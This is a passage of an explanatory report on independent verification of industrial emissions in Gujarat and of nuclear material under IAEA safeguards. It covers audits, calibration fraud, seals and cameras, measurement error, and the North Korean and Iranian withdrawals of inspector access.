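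The court had anticipated the conflict of interest. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. But *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that auditors, plants and regulators all considered the audits unreliable.

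The prices support that view. Most of the plants were textile plants, and a proper audit of one cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants paid about 24,000 on average, and some people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At these prices, an auditor who took all the required samples would lose money. Several of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit business because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

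The researchers and the board tested a reform at 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They left 240 plants under the old system and moved the other 233, chosen at random, to a new one. For the plants in the new system:

- the researchers assigned the auditors at random;
- a central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees;
- technical staff from other institutions, mostly engineering colleges, repeated the measurements after a random 20 per cent of visits.

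In the second year, the most accurate third of auditors earned 52,500 rupees for each audit and the least accurate third earned 35,000.

The re-checks, which also covered some plants under the old system, showed that auditors tended to report false readings just inside the legal limit. The table shows the share of particulate readings that fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

| | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
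|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, the auditors' figure was 54 percentage points higher than the re-checkers'. The reform cut the gap to 25 points, a large improvement that still left a good deal of misreporting.

The plants then polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, an independent survey found that particulate concentrations averaged below 200 at plants in the new system and above 250 at the others, against a legal limit of 150. Organic pollution in waste water, measured by the oxygen that bacteria need to break it down, was about half as high at plants in the new system as at the others. The plants hadn't received new limits or equipment, so they probably cut pollution because they expected the regulator to learn their true emissions.

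The experiment changed the auditors' appointment, pay and supervision together, so it can't show which change mattered most. The new fee was much higher than the usual price, and some auditors may have become more accurate because they could afford to do the work.

The researchers also tested more frequent government inspections. At a randomly chosen half of a larger group of plants, the average number of inspections rose from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. The board issued more than twice as many citations to these plants but did not significantly increase costly sanctions, such as closing a plant or cutting off its electricity. Pollution did not fall significantly in the preliminary results.

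### Surat's monitors before the market

Even accurate audits covered only a few days a year, so Gujarat turned to continuous monitors. It began in Surat, a textile city where hundreds of small factories burn coal and lignite. *Monitoring Industrial Pollution in India* (Sudarshan, 2023) reports that many factories bought the cheapest device available and that suppliers had few trained staff to repair the devices. It took about two years for the monitors to become usable.

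The monitors were also easy to falsify during calibration. Many of them detect the electric charge that dust particles induce as they pass a probe, so someone has to work out how much dust a given signal represents. Technicians take about nine manual samples while the boiler runs at different loads, then fit a straight line:

y = a + b × x

Here x is the signal, y is the concentration of dust, and a and b are constants that the technicians calculate from the samples. If the correct values are a = 0 and b = 20, a signal of 10 means 200 milligrams per cubic metre, which is over the limit of 150. If the technicians instead enter b = 12, the same signal produces a reading of 120. Every later reading will be 40 per cent too low, even though the device works correctly and nobody needs to touch it again.

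The factories paid for the calibration, just as they had paid for their audits. In 2017 the board noticed that monitors calibrated by the factories gave consistently lower readings than earlier manual inspections. It ordered independent calibrations, which produced very different constants and much higher emissions readings, according to *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2020). The board also began looking for suspicious patterns, such as readings that never changed or suddenly dropped. In double-blind calibration, one team collected the samples and a separate laboratory tested them.

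The researchers then tested whether working monitors alone reduced pollution. They randomly assigned 141 plants to install monitors early and 139 to install them later. By June 2019, 97 per cent of the operating plants in the first group were sending data to the board, and none in the second group were.

Average dust concentrations fell by 45 per cent between the first and last surveys, from 338 to 185 milligrams per cubic metre. They fell in both the monitored group and the comparison group, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two. Without the comparison group, the board might have credited the monitors with the decline.

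The trial can't rule out a small effect. Pollution varied far more between plants than the researchers had assumed when planning the trial, and about 40 per cent of the later group had already installed monitors, though without connecting them to the board. In an analysis that gives less weight to a few extremely dirty plants, a reduction of more than about 14 per cent is still unlikely.

The regulator's response may explain this. Its published plan was to text the five worst plants each week. Plants that stayed on the list would get a letter, then a meeting, and after four weeks a visit to take a manual sample. A plant that failed this test would receive a legal notice. Sudarshan found that the regulator sent the messages and held the meetings, but plants with connected monitors were no more likely to receive a manual test or a legal notice. Legal action was more likely after a high manual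 reading, but not after a high monitor reading.

Indian law encouraged this, because only manual samples were admissible as grounds for a penalty. The same rule weakened a 2014 national order requiring large plants in 17 industries to install monitors. Inspectors could use the monitors' readings to decide where to go, but not to punish anyone.

### What changed when readings cost money

In September 2019 the board opened a market in permits to emit dust. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the market with 318 Surat plants, all of which had to install monitors. The researchers randomly assigned 162 plants to the market and left the other 156 under the existing rules. The trial ran until April 2021, with a long break for the COVID-19 lockdown.

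Each permit allowed a plant to emit one kilogram of dust during a period of four to six weeks. The board gave out 80 per cent of the permits free and auctioned the rest, and plants could trade permits with each other. It first capped total emissions at 280 tons a month, then lowered the cap in steps to 170.

Before trading began, each plant paid the board a deposit, typically 200,000 rupees. If a plant emitted more than its permits allowed, the board deducted 200 rupees from the deposit for every excess kilogram, and the plant had to replace the money. A plant that was 500 kg short would lose 100,000 rupees, half the typical deposit, while the missing permits would have cost about 6,350 rupees at the average bid in the first period. The board no longer needed a manual sample or a court case to impose a penalty, and it fined a couple of plants in the first period.

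As in the United States, plants had to accept rising substitute figures for missing data. Plants in the market reported more reliably than plants outside it, which suggests that some of the earlier breakdowns were avoidable.

Plants in the market emitted 20 to 30 per cent less dust than those outside it. They held enough permits in 99 per cent of cases. Before the market opened, 66 per cent of plants complied with the old limit on concentration, although the two figures measure compliance with different obligations. The researchers also estimate that the market reduced the running costs of pollution control by 11 per cent for the same level of emissions, because plants that could cut pollution cheaply made more of the cuts.

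Plants in both groups had monitors, so the monitors alone can't explain the difference. The market introduced a cap, trading and automatic fines, and the experiment tested all three together. A stricter cap might have reduced pollution without trading if the fines had been equally certain.

A more serious doubt is that the researchers compared emissions using the plants' own monitors, and only plants in the market could save money by making theirs read low. If those plants had falsified their calibration, the market would appear more effective than it was. The board's independent calibrations and statistical checks reduce this risk, but plants gain more from a false reading as permit prices rise.

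The policy has spread despite these uncertainties. Gujarat has been setting up a second dust market in Ahmedabad, and neighbouring Maharashtra has been developing a market for SO2, according to *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*.

### Who appoints, pays and disciplines the checker

The Gujarat audit reform suggests that operators should not choose the people who check their recorders. An auditor whom a plant can dismiss has to please the plant to keep its business. Random assignment removes that pressure, and a fixed fee from a common fund prevents the plant from openly paying more for a better result. But an assigned auditor can still take a bribe, so someone has to repeat some of the measurements.

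Operators can still pay for the audits. The researchers proposed charging the plants and passing the money through the regulator. They estimated that proper audits would cost an extra $400 per plant each year and re-checks another $180, which would roughly double the average price of an audit. That increase is modest for a factory but more than plants would pay voluntarily.

Duflo and colleagues argue against re-checking very few audits and punishing false ones severely. This may seem cheaper, but re-checkers can be bribed too. An auditor judged on a single re-check has a great deal to gain from corrupting one person. Frequent re-checks by different people make this harder to arrange.

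An independent checker is of limited use if the operator knows when to expect a visit, as at Berkshire Power. Sudarshan describes a Surat plant whose continuous readings dropped while officials took a manual sample and rose again afterwards. Randomly assigning the tester wouldn't have prevented either deception, but an unannounced visit might have.

The authorities that verify emissions also need constraints. China's local governments under-reported pollution because they were judged on pollution levels, and the Gujarat board collected readings from Surat for months without using them to bring cases. The emissions market left the board less discretion because its rules fixed the fine in advance and the board already held the money to cover it.

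## IAEA seals and cameras inside nuclear plants

Truck companies and power plants buy and maintain their own recorders. In a nuclear plant, the IAEA owns the seals and many of the cameras, while the inspected state or a company there owns the plant. Inspectors visit only from time to time, so the operator still has custody of the equipment between visits. The seals and cameras stay in the operator's buildings and usually depend on its lighting and electricity.

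By mid-2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, which provide for such inspections, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). In 2025, the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

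The inspected state has a say in what the IAEA installs, unlike a haulage company, which has no such say over its tachographs. Under the verification agreement described in *Containment and Surveillance* (2008), the agency may apply seals and install cameras if the two sides have agreed on them in a more detailed companion document.

### Why inspectors seal what they have measured

The IAEA's main method is accounting. The operator keeps records of its nuclear material, the state reports them to the agency, and inspectors compare the reports with what they find. The IAEA's 2011 equipment handbook describes three levels of checking. Inspectors first count items such as fuel assemblies to see whether any are missing. They then weigh items or measure their radiation, to an accuracy of a few per cent, to check whether part of the contents is missing. To detect small thefts repeated over a long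 time, they send samples to a laboratory that can usually measure to better than 1 per cent.

Repeating all this at every visit would be expensive, so inspectors use seals and cameras to let them keep relying on earlier measurements. If they measure the contents of a container, seal it, and find both seal and container intact a year later, they can still rely on the original measurement. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. A seal can't correct a mistake in the original measurement, because it holds no information about the contents.

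Seals also help inspectors who return after a long absence. After the United States and Iran reached an interim accord in June 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said inspectors would first check whether the seals on previously inspected material were intact and whether any material was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*).

### The life of a metal seal

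Since the 1960s, the IAEA's standard seal has been a small copper and brass cap that closes over the ends of a wire. Each has a number and a unique pattern of scratches and solder smears on its inner surface. The agency records this pattern before an inspector uses the seal.

At the plant, the inspector loops the wire through the closure of a container, hatch or equipment cabinet, so that nobody can open it without disturbing the wire. The inspector puts the ends of the wire into the base of the seal, snaps on the cap and records the seal's location. The seal often stays in place for months or years.

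On a later visit, an inspector examines the container and the wire, cuts the wire and fits a new seal. The old seal goes back to IAEA headquarters in Vienna, where staff compare the inside of the cap with the earlier image. A different pattern would mean someone had replaced the seal with a counterfeit.

The metal seal is cheap, and inspectors can attach it quickly, which limits their exposure to radiation. But the agency has to examine about 20,000 a year by eye, and it learns of a counterfeit only after the seal reaches Vienna. If someone swapped a seal soon after an inspector attached it, a year or more could pass before anyone noticed.

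The IAEA has used a replacement for the metal seal since about 2022 and was still phasing it in as of mid-2025. The new seal is made of aluminium and polycarbonate and needs no tools or battery. According to the IAEA's account of a public demonstration, its parts have unique patterns etched into their surfaces, which an inspector checks on site with a handheld reader. The reader also records who attached the seal, where and when, which staff used to track by hand.

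### Other kinds of seal

The agency chooses a seal according to where it will be and how often the operator needs to open the container.

| Seal | What makes each one unique | How inspectors check it | Does it record when someone opened it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | Scratches and solder smears | In Vienna, after removal | No |
| New passive seal | Etched patterns | On site, with a handheld reader | No |
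| Fibre-optic loop | Random pattern of fibre ends | On site, by shining light into the loop | No |
| Underwater bolt | Random arrangement of metal discs | On site, with ultrasound | No |
| Electronic seal | Secret cryptographic keys | On site or remotely | Yes |

The fibre-optic seal uses a bundle of plastic fibres instead of a wire. When an inspector closes it, the fibre ends form a random pattern that a camera can photograph. The underwater bolt holds down the lid of a spent fuel container. Removing the bolt breaks part of it, but its metal discs remain readable, so inspectors can still identify it.

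An electronic seal sends a pulse of light around a fibre-optic loop about eight times a second and records the date, time and duration of every opening. The seal suits a door that the operator has to use regularly, because inspectors can compare each opening with the operator's declared activities. If somebody breaks into the housing, the seal erases its cryptographic keys and can no longer produce valid data. The IAEA has begun replacing its main electronic seal with a newer model, which it had installed at eight facilities in four states by mid-2025.

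These seals protect only a container's closure. Someone might cut into the container elsewhere and weld it shut again. To detect this, the IAEA has a laser scanner that maps the dents, cracks and corrosion on a container's surface, so that inspectors can compare the map with an earlier one. They used the scanner on spent fuel casks in Canada in 2024. Another system detects anyone who enters a storage area, so inspectors may not need to seal every cask in it. The IAEA had installed this system at five facilities by the end of 2024.

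### What a camera can show

Cameras are most useful where little normally happens, such as at a spent-fuel pond. The agency usually installs at least two, which together cover the whole area. They take pictures often enough that anyone moving an item will appear in at least two, which shows the direction of movement.

If removing a fuel container takes at least ten minutes, a camera that takes a picture every five minutes will record the removal at least twice. It will also take about 105,000 pictures a year, nearly all showing nothing of interest, so inspectors use software to pick out the ones in which something has changed. By mid-2025 the IAEA had also authorised the use of deep learning, a form of AI, to analyse images at seven Canadian facilities, and it reports that inspectors spend substantially less time on review as a result.

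A camera signs each image together with a counter or the time, which prevents someone from passing off last month's pictures as today's. The agency also encrypts the images, partly to protect the operator's commercial secrets. According to an IAEA fact sheet, the agency's current cameras have three layers of cryptographic protection and a tamper-indicating housing.

As with truck recorders, a valid signature doesn't show that the sensor received a true signal. Someone could try to deceive a camera by tampering with the view in front of its lens, and in 2011 the IAEA was developing a laser rangefinder to counter this. The pictures are also inconclusive if the lights go out, whether by accident or because the operator turned them off, so the agency developed a battery-powered lamp as a backup.

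Since 1997 the IAEA has also received data remotely from some seals, cameras and radiation detectors. These devices also send data on their own condition, including battery levels and signs of tampering, which the agency's technicians normally review daily. A camera that stores its data on site can fail just after a visit and leave a gap of months in its records. In Ukraine, where the war has restricted inspectors' access to some sites, remote data have helped the agency maintain continuity of knowledge.

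The IAEA reports that seals, cameras and other monitoring systems were available more than 99.9 per cent of the time in the year to June 2025. This is good evidence of reliability, but a system that someone had deceived would also count as available.

### How operators share equipment

The IAEA shares some equipment with operators or with national and regional inspectorates, because installing two sets of instruments to take the same measurements would waste money and space. At one type of plutonium plant, for instance, the operator owns a network of 142 neutron detectors that the agency also uses to track plutonium in the process area.

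The agency must be able to trust such equipment even when it doesn't own it. One solution is to put the parts that handle sensitive data inside a sealed core. In the current camera, people outside the agency can replace parts outside the core without being able to forge images. Several parties can also check the same image, since each needs only the public key.

Sharing the results is riskier, because operators who saw the agency's measurements first could adjust their declarations to match. In 2009 the IAEA introduced an automated system that releases the agency's data for a facility only after the operator or state has submitted an encrypted declaration, so the operator has to commit to a figure without knowing what the agency measured.

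Operators may also have to handle more of the sealing. Sweden plans to bury its spent fuel, which would require someone to seal casks before shipment and to check and remove the seals on arrival, about once a day for several decades. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) argues that sending an inspector each time would overburden the IAEA. The agency already lets operators attach one type of electronic seal, if an inspector verifies it before anyone removes it. If operators also removed the seals, the agency would have to rely much more on the electronic record.

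### How measurement error can hide a bomb's worth of plutonium

Seals work well on fuel assemblies, which operators can count and store. They are less useful in a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel in acid and extracts the plutonium. Such a plant handles liquids and powders, so inspectors cannot count items and have to rely on a material balance:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

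The result would be zero if every measurement were perfect and no material were missing, but it rarely is. The IAEA compares the gap with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium.

Consider a large plant, with invented figures for one year:

| | Plutonium (kg) | Standard error | Error in kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 500 | 1% | 5 |
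| Receipts | 8,000 | 0.3% | 24 |
| Shipments | 7,900 | 0.2% | 16 |
| Closing stock | 590 | 1% | 6 |

The material unaccounted for is 500 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 590 = 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. But if the measurement errors are independent, their combined size is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 30 kg. With these instruments, a plant that had diverted nothing would still show a gap of at least 10 kg, in either direction, in about three years out of four.

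Suppose the IAEA investigates only when the apparent loss exceeds 49 kg, a threshold that an honest plant would cross one year in twenty. If the operator diverted 8 kg, the chance of crossing it would rise from 5 per cent to only about 8 per cent. The agency would not have a 95 per cent chance of noticing unless the operator took about 98 kg, or twelve significant quantities.

The error rates in the example are not unusually poor. For dissolved spent fuel, the IAEA handbook lists random and systematic errors of 0.2 per cent each, which combine to nearly 0.3 per cent before sampling error is included. Repeating a measurement reduces the random error but not the systematic one. In this plant, an instrument that reads receipts 0.1 per cent too low would conceal 8 kg a year.

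An operator who knew the instruments' errors could keep each false declaration within the expected range. The IAEA may therefore keep its measurements secret until it has recalibrated the instrument.

Japan's reprocessing plant at Tokai shows how large the gaps can become. In January 2003 an official said the plant had extracted 6,890 kg of plutonium since 1977, 206 kg less than originally estimated, the newspaper Dawn reported. The official attributed most of the difference to measurement problems and miscalculation. OODA Loop's *Japan 'loses' 206kg of plutonium* puts the shortfall at 3 per cent, compared with a normal error of 1 per cent or less for liquid plutonium. The shortfall was calculated from an estimate of how much plutonium the fuel should have yielded, so it is a cruder figure than a balance based on measured receipts, and it isn't evidence of theft.

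Plutonium can also remain in the equipment. In 1994 Japanese officials confirmed that 154 pounds (70 kg) of unaccounted-for plutonium had collected as dust inside 17 glove boxes on a fuel production line at Tokai, according to WISE's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994). The explanation was innocent, but nearly nine significant quantities had been missing from the accounts.

*Data*, published by the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC, points out that yearly gaps of less than 8 kg can add up to more than 8 kg over several years. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* argues for forbidding large reprocessing and fuel plants unless inspectors can give highly credible assurances that they would detect all significant diversions. Drawing up balances more often would help the agency notice a sudden large loss, but would help less with a slow one.

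Seals and cameras partly make up for this weakness. Someone diverting plutonium has to get it out of the building as well as falsify the accounts, and the agency can monitor the possible routes. The handbook says this monitoring is more important in large plants, where it is hard to meet the agency's targets through accounting alone.

### How quickly testers defeated seals

The case for relying on seals is weaker than their widespread use suggests. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, a team led by Roger Johnston spent years trying to open and reclose seals without leaving a trace an inspector would notice. Johnston and Garcia reported on 94 seals in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, and the team's total later reached 244. The seals ranged from simple mechanical ones to electronic ones, and the most expensive cost about 10,000 times as much as the cheapest.

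Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that the team defeated every seal it examined. The attacks took from three seconds to two hours, averaging four minutes, and required only tools and materials that almost anyone could obtain. On average, a seal that cost a dollar more took less than a second longer to defeat.

Johnston has long argued that good training and careful inspection matter more than an expensive seal. The tests support part of this argument, since they show that price is a poor guide to security, but they didn't measure how much training helps. Measuring that would require giving trained and untrained inspectors the same mixture of intact and defeated seals and comparing how many of the defeated ones each group caught. The argument is still plausible, because a seal is useful only if somebody can recognise the signs of tampering.

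About a fifth of the seals had some role in nuclear safeguards, so the results matter to the IAEA as well as to shipping companies. But the figure doesn't show how many were IAEA seals, since countries also use seals to protect their own nuclear material from thieves. The tests also predate the seals the agency is now introducing.

*Nuclear Safeguards and Security* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2005) recommended testing by people who think like attackers. The IAEA has an independent body look for weaknesses in every seal it authorises and in its unattended monitoring systems. This independent testing is a stronger safeguard than the American truck regulator's old practice of accepting makers' own certificates. But it can't prove that no weakness remains, and outsiders have little detail to judge the results by.

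### Why the agency uses two devices

When nuclear material would be hard to measure again, the IAEA often covers each plausible route for removing it with two devices that work differently, such as a seal and a camera, so that one fault or method of tampering won't defeat both.

If a seal and a camera each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a diversion, and their failures are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. If whatever defeats one always defeats the other, the chance stays at 20 per cent. A second seal of the same type might therefore add little protection, and a seal and a camera that share a power supply might both fail in one blackout.

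Using cameras alongside seals makes a quick attack on a seal less useful. Someone who needs four minutes to defeat a seal might finish between two pictures taken five minutes apart, but a heavy container that takes ten minutes to move would still appear in the pictures. The protection is weaker for a small item that a person could carry away quickly, unless the agency shortens the interval or has movement trigger the camera.

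### What a broken seal proves

A broken seal shows that something has disturbed the closure since the last check, but not who did it, whether they meant to, or whether any material is missing. A forklift can snap a wire, and a technician can open the wrong cabinet. The same ambiguity helped the defendants in the British ankle-tag cases.

Accidental seal breaks can outnumber tampering. If one seal in a thousand broke accidentally each year (an invented rate), the IAEA would find about 24 broken seals among the 24,000 it verifies. If a state had also tampered with one, only 4 per cent of the broken seals would be evidence of cheating. Treating every broken seal as proof of a violation would produce many false accusations, but ignoring them would let a state pass off tampering as an accident.

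The agency can avoid both mistakes by checking the material itself. Its standard safeguards agreement requires the state to report without delay any unexpected change in containment that would allow someone to remove material. Inspectors can examine the seal and the camera record for the period. An electronic seal narrows the search by recording when it was opened. If the evidence doesn't establish what happened, inspectors have to count or measure the material again and attach a new seal.

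An operator who promptly reports an accident therefore has little to fear if the material is still there, apart from the disruption of a new measurement. Repeated accidents would be more suspicious, especially if they coincided with failures of the lights or cameras. Spent fuel in a closed cask is the hardest case because it is difficult to measure without opening the cask. A second, independent device is valuable there because it may preserve continuity of knowledge when the first one breaks.

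In the best-known cases of broken seals, North Korea and Iran removed them openly, and in 2005 Iran notified the IAEA first, as *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises* recounts.

It is hard to tell from public information how often anyone has secretly tampered with IAEA seals. The agency keeps detailed inspection data confidential, and the total it publicised for 2025 is for all verified seals, with no separate count of those that were broken or suspect. If a state resealed a container perfectly, inspectors would count the seal as intact and have nothing to report.

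## North Korea and Iran: when the state removes the seals

A state that wants to cheat secretly has to leave the IAEA's seals looking intact, but a state can also remove them openly and expel the inspectors. North Korea did both within three weeks in 2002, while Iran has withdrawn access in stages since 2021.

### North Korea in December 2002

In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed at the site to monitor the freeze. Their seals and cameras covered a small reactor, a reprocessing plant and a pond with about 8,000 spent fuel rods. The rods held an estimated 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, which is more than three significant quantities.

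In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of running a secret uranium enrichment programme, and the following month the United States and its partners suspended the oil deliveries. On 12 December North Korea announced that it would restart its plants and asked the IAEA to remove the seals and cameras. The agency asked for talks first. From about 22 December North Korean staff cut the seals and disabled the cameras themselves, finishing at all the frozen plants within days. The inspectors left on 31 December. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which obliges most states to accept inspections.

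The IAEA knew immediately which seals the staff had cut and roughly how much plutonium the fuel rods behind them contained. Once its inspectors had left, it could no longer check whether the rods were still in the pond.

In February 2003 the agency's 35-state Board of Governors reported North Korea to the UN Security Council. The council discussed the case in April but took no action, partly because China objected. North Korea restarted the reactor, said it had reprocessed all the rods, and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The council imposed broad sanctions only then, almost four years after the seals were cut. Inspectors returned in 2007 under a new agreement, but North Korea expelled them in April 2009 and tested a second bomb the next month.

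The seals gave clear warning about the plutonium but not about uranium enrichment, because the agency had no equipment where that work was going on. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

### How Iran withdrew access

Under a 2015 deal with six world powers, Iran limited its enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions. It also accepted more monitoring than its basic safeguards agreement requires. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to drop its commitments a year later.

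| Date | What the IAEA lost | What it still had |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Access to recordings from the extra cameras and monitors | The recordings themselves, stored in Iran, and regular inspections of enrichment plants |
| June 2022 | The extra cameras and monitors | About forty other cameras and regular inspections |
| June 2025 | Access to the bombed plants and their uranium | Visits to most undamaged plants |
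| February 2026 | Access to the other undamaged plants | Visits to the Bushehr power station, and satellite images |

On 21 February 2021, two days before the extra monitoring was due to end under a new Iranian law, Iran and the IAEA agreed that the equipment would keep running for up to three months and that Iran would hold the recordings. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), Iran agreed in May to keep the recordings for another month. After that the agency had only informal indications that its equipment was still working. Cameras that don't send their data to Vienna need servicing at least every three months, so Iran could also end the recording by keeping the technicians out.

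In September 2021 Iran agreed to let inspectors service the equipment and change the memory cards. The used cards would stay in Iran under one Iranian seal and one IAEA seal (IAEA, 2021). Iran then opened every site except a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts, and its ambassador said the agreement had never covered Karaj (Murphy, 2021, *Iran Fails to Fully Honour Agreement on Monitoring Equipment, IAEA Says*).

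Suspected sabotage had hit the Karaj workshop on 23 June, after which Iran took down the agency's four cameras. When inspectors saw them in September, one was destroyed, another was badly damaged and two looked intact. The destroyed camera's memory was missing. An Iranian official said the attack had destroyed it (Press TV, *Iran official says IAEA camera memory destroyed in June attack*, 2021). That is plausible, but someone hiding the footage could say the same. Iran allowed replacement cameras in December, but the agency could not be certain that the workshop had made nothing in the meantime.

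On 8 June 2022 the IAEA's Board censured Iran for failing to explain nuclear material found at three undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency to remove the extra equipment. Over the next three days inspectors removed 27 cameras, a device that measured enrichment at the Natanz plant and a flow monitor at a heavy water plant. They left the equipment in Iran under seal.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the same day, and the IAEA planned to inspect it on the 13th. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety.

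On 2 July 2025, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Nuclear Engineering International reported that the law bars inspectors from nuclear sites unless the Supreme National Security Council approves. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but the UN then reimposed sanctions, and Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November. The Associated Press reported that inspectors did reach nearly all the undamaged plants at least once between June 2025 and February 2026.

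New American and Israeli attacks on 28 February 2026 stopped inspections again. After the interim accord in June, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said inspections would go ahead (Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)). In late November the bombed plants were still closed to inspectors. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, has said that routine inspections continue at sites that were not attacked, but the IAEA's only inspections in the latest quarter were at Bushehr.

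### What the IAEA can no longer verify

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), issued in June, estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium when the 2025 attacks began. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched to as much as 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent typical of weapons. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the 60 per cent material and estimated the rest from the plants' operating records. A year later, the agency couldn't determine the size, composition or location of the stock, how many centrifuges Iran had, or whether Iran was still enriching uranium.

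The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks of such highly enriched material. By November 2026 inspectors had missed about seventeen in a row.

The Isfahan plant is a different problem, because inspectors have never seen it. The IAEA doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex that was among the targets in 2025. Since February 2021 Iran has refused to follow the rule that states must declare a new plant as soon as they decide to build it. The IAEA could not have detected the plant with seals or cameras, because it can install them only at sites it knows about.

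Satellite images provide a limited cross-check. They showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but the agency can't tell whether the vehicles were moving the uranium or clearing rubble. Grossi told an Argentine newspaper that the uranium was still where it had been during the 2025 war. He may be right, but his inspectors haven't been able to verify this on site.

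### Why a gap is hard to fill

Inspectors can still review a recording that a state has withheld if its seals are intact. The recordings from February 2021 to June 2022 cover 472 days. If all 27 cameras ran throughout and took a picture every five minutes, they produced about 3.7 million pictures. The Institute for Science and International Security (2022), an American research group, called reviewing the footage an enormous task. Software could shorten the review, and the result would still be evidence of what happened in front of the cameras.

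After June 2022 the IAEA had nothing to review. Its *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) warned that if the interruption lasted more than three to four weeks, the agency would need much stricter measures to check Iran's declarations. The agency didn't explain the limit, but one likely reason is that a workshop can make only a limited amount in a month.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a workshop can make ten centrifuge rotors a day. During a twelve-week gap in monitoring, or 60 working days, it could make 600. If Iran declares 400 and inspectors find them all, the workshop could still have made another 200. Some of the groups of linked centrifuges at Natanz contain up to 164 machines, so 200 undeclared rotors could supply a group of that size in a secret plant.

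Production records could reduce the uncertainty. If the workshop received enough material for 450 rotors and scrapped 40, at most ten are unaccounted for. But the workshop wrote those records itself, and an undeclared delivery wouldn't appear in them. Inspectors would have to compare the records with suppliers' invoices, scrap and stocks of parts. The uncertainty grows with every month of the gap.

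In September 2022, twelve weeks into the gap, the IAEA said it would need all of Iran's related records, additional inspection powers, and proof that the stored recordings were complete. Even with these, it expected "considerable challenges" in matching Iran's declared centrifuges and heavy water to the situation before February 2021.

Uranium is easier in one respect, because inspectors can measure it again. If they found all 440.9 kg, their long absence would matter much less. But the bombing may have buried or dispersed some of the material, so a shortfall would be hard to interpret. At 60 per cent enrichment, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. If a tenth of the stock were missing, inspectors would have to decide whether about 26 kg of uranium-235 was under the rubble or in a secret store. The IAEA's significant quantity for highly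 enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235, enough for a bomb.

Where the recorder keeps its data also affects how much inspectors lose when a state refuses to hand it over. Iran could withhold more than fifteen months of recordings because they were stored in Iran. If the cameras had sent their pictures to Vienna, the agency would have had everything up to the moment of disconnection. Iran would have had to agree to that, and a state may refuse because it values the leverage it gets from holding the recordings. The Associated Press described the withheld footage as a pressure tactic to restore the 2015 deal.

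### Iran's reasons and the IAEA's replies

Iran's stated reasons have changed over time. In 2022 it said the extra monitoring was a goodwill gesture that the IAEA had come to treat as a duty (IRNA's *Iran Stops IAEA’s Beyond Safeguards Cameras* (2022)). That argument had some force for the 27 cameras, which went beyond the basic safeguards agreement, but it doesn't apply to inspections of declared uranium, which the agreement requires.

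Since 2025 Iran has mainly cited the attacks as its justification. In February 2026 it told the IAEA that the attacks had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The agency acknowledged that the situation was unprecedented but said Iran could not suspend the agreement under any circumstances. Grossi responded to the argument that inspectors would be in danger by saying that they had kept working in Ukraine, which he considered a worse war zone (The Jerusalem Post (2026)).

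Eslami has also said that the IAEA can't claim a right to inspect bombed sites until there are rules for doing so. The Cairo agreement set out procedures covering all declared plants, but Iran cancelled it. In November 2026 Eslami demanded that the agency first condemn the attacks, according to Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026). Grossi has repeatedly said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but Iran wants him to condemn the United States and Israel.

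A spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry went further and said the alleged non-compliance stemmed from the attacks (Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026)). The attacks could explain the lack of access since June 2025, but not the Board's finding of 12 June 2025, which came a day before the first bombs and concerned failures since 2019.

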